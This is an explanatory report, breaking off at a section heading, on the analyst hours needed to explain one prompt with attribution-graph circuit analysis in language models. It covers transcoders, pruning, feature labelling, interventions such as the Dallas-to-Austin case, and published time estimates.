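# Analyst hours per explained prompt: the human cost of circuit analysis in language models

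## What an analyst does to explain one prompt

Circuit analysis is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computation inside it. For a language model, a trained analyst starts with a short text and the next word the model produced, and uses software to trace the internal steps that led from one to the other. The analyst then reads the result, works out what its parts represent, and tests whether the explanation is right. Researchers report that this manual work takes an hour or more for one short prompt.

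A simple factual prompt shows the whole procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed it with "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. Both routes produce the same word, so an analyst has to look inside the model to find out how it reached the answer.

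### From neurons to features

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one new token at a time. Their attention layers move information between token positions, and their MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of artificial neurons. Most of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, so an analyst is unlikely to find one that responds only to "Texas". The common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is active.

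A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and approximates the layer's output with many more units, called features. Its training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often matches a concept that a person can recognise, such as a particular word or the state of Texas. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also produces sparse features, but it only reconstructs the model's activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a transcoder, which imitates what the MLP does with its input. An analyst can therefore follow the effect of one feature on another.

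For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads from the model at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, shows why this helps a reader. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model does pass Copenhagen along from layer to layer, the shorter graph hides that.

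*ADAG* (2026), an automated tracing pipeline, builds its graphs directly from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, keeping the neurons whose contribution to the output exceeds a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored clearly better than thresholded neurons on their measures of interpretability, though they too expect neuron graphs to yield insights.

### One prompt, one target token

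Transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly, and their errors compound from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model by adding back the exact difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token position. They also copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and hold them fixed. On that prompt, the corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output, and the direct effects of features on one another become linear, so they can be added up.

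An attribution graph is a map of this patched model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the output token, and error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, calculated as the source's activation times the weight of the connection. The edges entering a feature add up to that feature's input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones and can't be interpreted, so an analyst can't trace a path back past them.

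The graph covers one prompt because the added errors and the fixed attention patterns are specific to that prompt. Changing Dallas to Oakland requires a new graph. The graph covers one target token because the calculation works backwards from an output at one position, finding what contributed to it, then what contributed to those contributors, and so on. Explaining a whole sentence therefore takes many graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", they computed one graph for "rabbit" and another for the word "like" earlier in the line. Hanna and colleagues' public library, circuit-tracer, can include up to ten candidate tokens in a graph, but all must be for the same position.

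Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also can't explain why the model attended to a particular word, which for some prompts is all the analyst needs to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned Aunt Sally and broke off after a second "Aunt". The graph traced the completion "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to that word.

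### Pruning the graph

On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that affect the target token least.

To rank nodes by influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the weights entering each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives that of all three-step paths, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence of any node on any other. The program then keeps the most influential nodes up to a chosen share of the total influence on the output. This share is the pruning threshold, and lowering it leaves a smaller graph. The default is 0.8 for nodes, and a second cut then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. Pruning typically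 reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to get graphs that a person can manage.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt along paths with no error nodes. A high replacement score is much harder to achieve. If a single chain of three links loses a fifth of its influence to error at each link, its completeness score is 0.80 and its replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

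In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors too. The same rule extends to a subgraph that an analyst picks out by hand, where whatever is left ungrouped counts as lost. Ameisen and colleagues give the effect of the threshold for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
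| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Fewer nodes give the analyst less to read but always make the account less complete. Better transcoders reduce this tradeoff somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on 100 prompts, using Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The best scored 0.902 on completeness and 0.617 on replacement. The replacement score means that about 38% of the influence on the output still came from error nodes.

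### Labels, supernodes and the Dallas circuit

For each feature, the interface shows the passages of text where the feature is most active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. The analyst reads these and labels the feature. Features in early layers often respond to a specific word, and features in late layers often promote one ("say Austin"), so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. People often start at the output and search backwards, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

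Analysts can mislabel a feature even when the subject is simple. In a study of two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They had judged it from text examples and found the mistake only when they plotted its activity over all the possible sums. No such plot exists for features about subjects like refusing a request.

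Next the analyst merges features that play the same role into supernodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the prompt contained the word "Digital" and called for the acronym DAG. Three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers merged them. On another prompt, the same three features might need to stay separate. The right grouping depends on the claim the analyst wants to make, which is largely why Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping as "highly manual".

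For Dallas, the analyst ends up with a handful of named boxes and three routes between them:

- "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin".
- "capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin".
- "Dallas" promotes "say Austin" directly, without Texas.

The model therefore does reason in two steps, but it also uses a shortcut in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues stress that the diagram greatly simplifies the graph, which is already a simplification of the model.

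### Testing the account

The steps so far examine only the replacement model, which could produce the right output by a mechanism that the original does not use. The analyst therefore tests the account by intervening on the original model, suppressing or amplifying a group of features and checking whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each supernode in turn by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

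They then collected the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damage to almost any important part of a model might stop it from producing "Austin". A specific and predictable wrong answer suggests that the Texas features identify the state.

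Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and those of the California features by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely output, at 0.303. Their plot of these figures shows a slightly reworded prompt. The result holds in a second, unrelated model, although a tenfold activation is far from anything that occurs in normal use.

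Interventions also have weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues' method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. For this reason, they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring anything. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are coarse. They usually perturb whole supernodes, and they try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. This makes graphs a sensible source of hypotheses, but analysts still need to test those hypotheses with interventions.

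### Computing, training and reading

Three kinds of work go into an explanation like the one for Dallas, and computing the graph is the smallest. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public release of the tools for open models. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts them, says on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that a graph of a user's own prompt takes a few seconds. Longer prompts have more active features and need more time and memory. Partly for that reason, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its calculations to the 7,500 most influential features per graph.

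Training the transcoder takes far more computing time, but it needs to happen only once per model because every later graph uses the same transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They estimate about 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

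The human cost of circuit analysis is the time people spend reading graphs, which starts again with each new graph. The unit is the analyst hour, which is one hour of a trained person's work on a circuit analysis, excluding the computer's running time. Training matters because Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface takes some time to master.

Those hours should produce a usable explanation, which is an account of the mechanism that the analyst finds satisfying and that has passed an intervention test. The analysis of the Dallas prompt meets this standard, but analyses of many other prompts do not. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying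 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. Their estimate does not require a passed intervention test, so the share of usable explanations may be lower. The hours spent on the other prompts still count toward the total.

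## The hours researchers have reported

Most researchers who report how long circuit analysis takes estimate one to a few hours for a short prompt. Nobody appears to have measured the time, so the published figures are estimates and recollections, and several repeat someone else's earlier figure. They also cover different tasks, from sorting the features of one graph into groups to producing a publishable study.

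### Statements from Anthropic

The earliest figure comes from Anthropic's March 2025 announcement of its two circuit-tracing papers. The company wrote that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Its researchers had direct experience of this work, having just studied ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku in depth.

The figure is still vague. Anthropic did not say how many analysts or prompts it had in mind, or whether the hours include time spent on intervention experiments or on the prompts where the analysis failed, which its researchers estimated were the majority. Anthropic also said that even after those hours, analysts understand only a fraction of the model's computation.

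In a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, said that getting from a prompt to "what happened" takes minutes once a team has built its infrastructure. He was probably talking about computing the graph, because elsewhere in the interview he describes researchers going through the features by hand to work out what each one means. If he meant the whole analysis, his estimate contradicts Anthropic's announcement.

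Ameisen also gave a rough figure for a larger piece of work, a short published update in which members of his team returned to a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training) from the original papers. He credited the update to "a couple of people" and thought the experiment and the diagram had taken a few days, but he cautioned that he had not done the work himself. Two people working eight hours a day for three days would have spent 48 analyst hours, though this is only an illustration, since he did not say whether they worked on it full time. They also had the team's tools and its earlier analysis of the same jailbreak, so a new case would probably take longer.

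Ameisen gave no such estimate for the original papers. When Latent Space's host suggested that a similar publication might take a month, Ameisen replied that it depends, and that these papers were unusually large. Some of the effort went into presentation. The team drew each diagram individually, and Ameisen said he had spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows". He also joked that the team had spent "millions" and involved tens of people to find out that Claude plans ahead, but he didn't say how much of that went into reading graphs.

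The second interview, in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, contains no figure for the time spent on a graph or a prompt. In it, Ameisen said that Anthropic's interpretability team was doing most of this exploration itself and that the tools had not yet spread to the rest of the company. Anthropic's "few hours" is therefore probably the time taken by specialists who worked alongside the people who built the tools, and an outside analyst might well need longer.

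### Where the two-hour figure comes from

Birardi and Paulo (2026) give the most specific figure. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, they write that an experienced circuit tracer reportedly needs "on the order of two hours per prompt" to read a graph manually. They mention this while discussing short factual prompts on Gemma-2 2B, but don't say whether it refers to that model.

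In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Birardi credited the figure to a video podcast by Neuronpedia. In the June 2026 version, he and Paulo instead cite a 2025 written work by Lindsey and others.

Patel, Zhang and Hu give a similar figure in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, writing that fully annotating a graph can take "one to two researcher-hours". They also cite Lindsey and others, and their reference list shows that they mean *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Birardi and Paulo seem to mean a different text, because they cite the work with the Dallas prompt as "2025a" and the source of the two hours as "2025b". Neither team quotes the sentence it relies on, so a reader can't easily tell whether the number was an estimate, an average or a record of one session.

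Birardi and Paulo's source may be *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. In the sections on what attribution graphs have revealed and where they fall short, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues count more than 7,000 graphs that users had generated on Neuronpedia, but do not say how long anyone spent reading one. They also announce a two-part YouTube series, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, which may be the video that Birardi first credited. If so, the two-hour figure began as a spoken remark, and the later citations make it look better supported than it is.

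The remark may still be accurate, since Paulo is one of the landscape report's authors and may know from experience how long the work takes. But the three written figures probably aren't three independent estimates. They all seem to originate with Anthropic's researchers and their close collaborators, so their agreement adds little evidence.

In the first version of his paper with Paulo, Birardi also claimed that his partly automated method cuts the initial interpretation of a circuit from about two hours to between 10 and 20 minutes. The two-hour figure comes from the video, so the comparison doesn't show how long the same person would take to interpret the same graph with and without the program. The shorter time also covers only a first pass, and Birardi says that people still need to validate the results.

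Birardi's manual work was much slower. Before he built the program, he worked through the Dallas graph by hand over several days, printing out the activations and annotating them. This first-hand account of one person's work on one graph is unusually concrete, but he was also looking for a better method as he went, and he did not say how many hours he worked each day.

| Source | Stated time | Model | Prompt | What the time covers | Basis |
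|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A few hours | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tens of words | Understanding the circuits found | Developer's estimate |
| Ameisen in Latent Space, June 2025 | Minutes | Claude | Not stated | Probably computing the graph | Spoken estimate |
| Ameisen in Latent Space, June 2025 | A few days | Claude | One jailbreak | Follow-up experiment and diagram | Recollection of colleagues' work |
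| Birardi, 2025 | Several days | Not stated | Dallas prompt | Annotating a graph by hand | First-hand recollection |
| Birardi, November 2025 | About 2 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Analysing one prompt, with experience | Credited to a video |
| Birardi, November 2025 | 10–20 minutes | Gemma-2 2B | Short and factual | Partly automated first pass | Author's estimate |
| Birardi and Paulo, June 2026 | About 2 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Reading one graph, with experience | Cites Lindsey and others |
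| *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026 | 1–2 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Fully annotating one graph | Cites the "Biology" paper |

### Annotating, understanding and publishing

Averaging these figures would be misleading because the work ends at a different point in each case. The mean of 1.5 hours and three eight-hour days, for example, is almost 13 hours, which nobody has reported for any of these jobs.

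Annotation ends when the analyst has sorted the important features into named supernodes, and even a "fully" annotated graph leaves most features out. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares a program's output with 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. On average, the annotators placed about 34 features in six or seven supernodes, which is only about 6% of the roughly 585 features in a graph at the pruning threshold used for the comparison.

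Annotation time therefore depends heavily on where the analyst stops. If each of those 15 graphs took one to two hours, a figure nobody has reported, the annotators spent roughly two to four minutes on each feature they grouped. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt contains 1,182 features. Labelling all of them at two minutes each would take about 39 hours, or several working days.

Stopping early makes the explanation less complete. The human annotation of the Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia groups 21 features into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo report a replacement score of 0.30 for it, which means that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output travels entirely through the features the annotator chose.

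To understand a prompt, the analyst has to decide, besides annotating, what the groups do together and whether that explains the output. Anthropic's few hours and Birardi's two hours both seem to refer to understanding, but neither Anthropic nor Birardi states, when giving the figure, that the analyst had tested the result on the original model. A usable explanation requires that test, so it could take longer than either figure.

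A published case study takes still more time. According to Ameisen's account in Latent Space, his team gathered the experimental results, ran interventions and had people check whether they believed the findings before working on the illustrations. An auditor would need the checks but could skip most of the drawing, so the few days that the jailbreak update took are a poor guide to how long an audit would take.

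### Circuit studies before 2025

Researchers were mapping circuits in language models before attribution graphs existed. According to the landscape report by Lindsey and colleagues, many earlier studies began with a specific hypothesis about a behaviour. Researchers tested it with interventions and with probes, which are simple detectors trained to find one chosen concept in a model's activations. This approach required them to guess a mechanism before testing it, whereas an attribution graph can show them one that nobody had thought of.

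One example is the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. After an earlier study identified a circuit for this task, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire examined it again with an attribution graph.

The graph showed something somewhat different. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and they promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Goodfire's researchers suggested that studying graphs for many years might give a more general view of the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues do not say how long either investigation took.

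Even if the months spent on an older study had been recorded exactly, they would be hard to compare with two hours for a prompt, because the two kinds of work produce different results. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers usually have to study many related prompts and work out what they have in common.

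An analyst could spend two hours on each of many addition prompts and still miss the general method that the model uses. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task do not seem to recover that structure. They show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering particular combinations of inputs.

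## Which steps take the time

In a straightforward circuit analysis, reading and labelling features probably takes the analyst more time than any other step. Researchers have described the steps in detail, but nobody appears to have published how long each one takes. The best evidence is indirect, namely how many features a graph contains and how many of them analysts use.

The analyst chooses a prompt and a target token, generates the graph and sets the pruning threshold. The analyst then labels the features, groups them and traces paths back from the output. The last steps are to form a hypothesis, test it with interventions and write up the result. If there is a problem at a late step, such as a failed intervention, the analyst may have to return to an earlier one.

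### Choosing a prompt and generating the graph

The analyst starts with a behaviour and looks for a short prompt where the model shows that behaviour at a single token. The model has to perform the task reliably, which can depend on the wording. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" in front of their addition problems because their small 18-layer model did much better with it.

A poor choice of target token can waste the whole analysis. Ameisen and colleagues computed a graph for a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with "B" as the target because 1945 was option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention. They investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but their account of the mechanism still involved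 a lot of conjecture.

The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues can also trace the difference between two candidate tokens, which is useful for questions such as why the model preferred "Austin" to "Houston".

Other questions need more than one prompt from the start. A graph normally shows only active features, so it can miss the cause when a model gives an answer because a feature was switched off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which gives the analyst two graphs to read. The time this step takes therefore depends on how many prompts the analyst needs or tries, and hardly at all on the size of each graph.

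People can generate graphs far faster than they can read them, because generating one takes almost no human time. Computing the more than 7,000 Neuronpedia graphs that Lindsey and colleagues counted in 2025 would take about ten hours, assuming five seconds each. Reading them at two hours each would take 14,000 analyst hours, or seven years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, though many of the graphs were probably quick trials that nobody needs to study.

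### Setting the pruning threshold

The analyst next decides how much of the graph to keep, weighing the number of nodes against the completeness and replacement scores. This takes a moment, but it largely determines how much the analyst has to read.

Birardi and Paulo report that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. Their settings cap a graph at 5,000, so some of the largest might otherwise have been bigger. Their graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses the same model with a different set of transcoders, and its graphs have about 585 nodes at a threshold of 0.7 and 40 to 80 at 0.4. The prompts at the two thresholds also differ, so the lower threshold may not account for the whole reduction.

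The same threshold can leave an analyst with very different amounts of work. On the acronym prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare thresholds, 0.7 left 27 nodes. The same setting left more than 20 times as many on average in the Gemma graphs, which came from a different model, with different transcoders and prompts.

Rework at this step usually means raising the threshold to keep more of the graph. If a path stops at a feature with no visible cause, pruning may have removed the cause. Raising the threshold can restore it, but also brings back many other features.

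### Reading and labelling features

For each feature, circuit-tracer's interface shows example passages, output tokens, the nodes that most affect the feature, and the nodes it most affects. The analyst uses this information to decide what the feature represents and whether it matters enough to save, which the interface calls pinning.

Suppose that each feature takes 30 seconds. This is an assumption, since nobody seems to have timed it, but it makes it possible to compare graphs of different sizes:

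| Features read | Source of the count | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Upper end of the range at threshold 0.4 | 40 minutes |
| 585 | Typical graph at threshold 0.7 | 4.9 hours |
| 1,182 | Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph | 9.9 hours |
| 5,000 | Upper end of Birardi and Paulo's range | 41.7 hours |

An analyst who spent two hours only on labelling would label 240 features, about 40% of the 585-node graph and 20% of the Dallas graph. To analyze either graph in two hours, an analyst would therefore have to skip most of the features.

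The human annotations are consistent with this. The Dallas annotation pins only 21 features, and the 15 annotated graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* group an average of 33.7 features each. The annotators probably looked at many more features than they kept. If the annotators of the 15 graphs read three features for every one they kept, they read about 100 per graph, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds per feature.

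Thirty seconds should be enough for a feature that responds to one word, but it may be too short for an abstract feature in the middle layers. A quick reading can also be wrong. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that is most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so an analyst might label it as a detector for "is". On five related prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and these positions all came just before "capital". The feature's role was to promote the word "capital". Their program ran the extra prompts automatically, but a person checking every feature this way would need far more than 30 seconds for each.

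Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels for the more abstract features revealed significant structure in the graphs. An analyst can therefore start with rough labels and later refine the ones the explanation depends on. Labelling time still grows with the number of features read, unless a program does part of the reading.

### Grouping features and tracing paths

Grouping features into supernodes reduces the number of relationships the analyst has to think about. There are 561 possible pairs among 34 features, but only 21 among seven supernodes.

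When grouping features, the analyst decides which differences between them matter for the prompt. According to Ameisen and colleagues, features may belong together because they respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar connections. The members of a group should generally promote one another and push later features in the same direction. If one member excites a later feature and another inhibits it, the analyst probably needs to split the group.

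Some features don't fit neatly into any group. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They did so because its response to Jordan's name was what mattered for that prompt.

When a model has to find a rhyme for "bent", Lindsey and colleagues see features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. They do not know whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. An analyst who puts all these features in one "rhymes with bent" group assumes the differences among them don't matter, and may have to regroup them later.

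Experience with one prompt saves only some of this work on the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An analyst who had built a "say during" group for one prompt would need to find its members again for another. Grouping time therefore grows with both the number of features kept and the number of prompts studied.

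Tracing means following the strongest connections back from the target token until they reach words in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that even a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of connections, so the analyst can follow only a few at each node. The work depends mainly on how many branches the analyst follows and how long they are. Following the five strongest inputs at each node for three steps back leads to at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 nodes, and usually fewer because paths share nodes. Going back two steps leads to at most 30.

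Analysts probably label and trace at the same time, since *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes people as often searching backwards from the output. This saves labelling time because the analyst reads only the features along the way, but a wrong turn near the output can make them miss a whole branch. When a path reaches an error node, the analyst can either look for another route or give up on that part of the explanation.

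### Forming and testing a hypothesis

To form a hypothesis, the analyst chooses an explanation for the grouped graph and predicts what would happen if part of the mechanism changed. The prediction has to be one that could prove the explanation wrong. This step takes longer when several explanations fit the same graph.

An intervention may support only part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The evidence for separate paths was still good, but the second result contradicted the explanation of the wrong digit.

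To run an intervention, the analyst chooses which features to change, by how much and in which layers. A bad setting can make a correct explanation look wrong. On a prompt that called for the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature group for saying "A" in the middle position. The group contained only one feature, and reversing its activation had only a minor effect on the output. They saw a larger effect when they set the activation to −5 times its original value.

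An intervention can also fail because it is too strong. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2 2B name the capital of a different US state by suppressing features for one state and amplifying features for another. They retried 42 failed swaps to Oklahoma with the amplification reduced from 20 to 5, and 37 worked. At the higher setting, the model had typically begun its answer with meaningless computer code.

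The choice of features mattered even more. Birardi and Paulo tested seven combinations of city, state and capital features. With amplification at 20, the best single combination worked on 43.6% of the swaps. Choosing the best combination for each swap raised the success rate to 69.8%, and adjusting the amplification as well raised it to 72.8%. A program ran all these attempts, but an analyst working by hand would have to choose the settings and check the output each time.

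Repeated attempts also make accidental successes more likely. In a similar test on products and their founders, Birardi and Paulo changed random features as a control. The control's success rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% when they tried several strengths. An analyst who tries many settings on the chosen features should try as many on unrelated features, which makes checking take longer.

The same controls show why an analyst should try to swap one answer for another instead of only suppressing the original. In three of the four subject areas that Birardi and Paulo tested, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. But a swap takes more reading. The swap from Texas to California that Hanna and colleagues made needed a second graph, for the Oakland prompt, which the analyst has to search but doesn't have to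 explain in full. Testing time grows with the number of hypotheses, the settings tried for each and the extra graphs needed.

### Writing up the result

For the write-up, the analyst reviews the saved groups and intervention results and decides which claims the evidence supports. Saving the work is easy because circuit-tracer stores the annotated circuit in the graph's URL.

Deciding what to leave out takes more thought. Ameisen and colleagues often omit necessary but uninteresting features from their diagrams, such as those that recognise a maths problem. This makes a diagram easier to read, but readers can't tell how much of the computation is missing. While writing, the analyst may also find a gap in the explanation and have to return to the graph. The time depends mostly on the number of claims, because each needs its own evidence.

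### What an analyst risks by skipping features

Skipping features saves time at almost every step, but it may leave out part of the mechanism. The 21 features in the Dallas annotation give a replacement score of 0.30. When Birardi and Paulo used a program to group 458 of the 1,182 features in their own graph, the score was 0.53, so almost half of the influence from the prompt to the output still passed through something outside the groups.

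A small selection of features can still capture an important mechanism. Birardi and Paulo used the human-annotated Dallas features to try to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about each of the other 49 states. They succeeded for 38 states, amplifying an average of only four features at a time, though a program had chosen which features to suppress. When they shuffled the labels on the human-annotated features, they succeeded for none.

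Heavy pruning also did little harm on similar prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* tested 100 questions that required the model to identify a state or country before naming its capital. At a threshold of 0.4, 99 of the graphs still contained features for that state or country.

But in both of these tests, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The Dallas circuit is one of the best-known examples in the field, and an analyst who expects to find "Texas" can safely ignore hundreds of other features. An analyst looking for an unexpected reason for a model's answer doesn't have that guide, and may stop after finding one plausible path without reaching another that contributes just as much.

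Reading only the most influential features is not a reliable solution either. In the same test with 49 states, Birardi and Paulo amplified the 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph and got "Austin" for only six states. The test measures how well features steer the model, not how well they explain it, but it suggests that ranking features by influence is a poor substitute for knowing what they represent.

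### An illustrative two-hour budget

The breakdown below shows how two hours might divide among the steps. All the minutes are assumptions, chosen to add up to the commonly repeated two-hour figure. The breakdown covers one short prompt that gives a readable graph, and it excludes the time spent choosing the prompt and setting the threshold.

| Step | Assumed minutes | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
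| Labelling | 50 | More features to read |
| Grouping | 20 | More features kept, or unclear roles |
| Tracing and forming a hypothesis | 20 | More or longer branches |
| Interventions | 20 | More hypotheses, settings or comparison graphs |
| Writing up | 10 | More claims to support |
| **Total** | **120** | |

An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each feature can read 100 features in 50 minutes. That would cover all of a graph pruned to 80 nodes, but only 17% of a graph with 585 nodes and 8% of one with 1,182. Reading 200 features would bring the total to 170 minutes, even if the other steps took no longer.

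Labelling takes the most time here only because the first hypothesis succeeds. If two hypotheses failed first, and each failure added another 20 minutes of tracing and 20 of interventions, the total would rise to 200 minutes. Tracing and interventions together would take 120 of those minutes, more than twice as long as labelling.

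## Timing an analysis so that figures can be compared

Two figures for analyst hours are comparable only if both analysts answered the same kind of question, stopped at the same point and produced explanations of similar quality. Published figures such as the two hours per prompt do not meet these conditions. To collect comparable figures, a team has to set the question and the stopping point beforehand, log time as the work happens, and test the finished explanation.

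Asking analysts afterwards how long they took isn't enough, especially if the aim is to test whether a tool saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They were better at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so an analyst's guesses may still be useful for ranking prompts. In a follow-up with 57 developers, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new ones, but both uncertainty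 ranges included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, partly because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Birardi's estimate of the time his program saves is the kind of judgement that developers in the first trial got wrong.

### Fixing the question and the stopping rule

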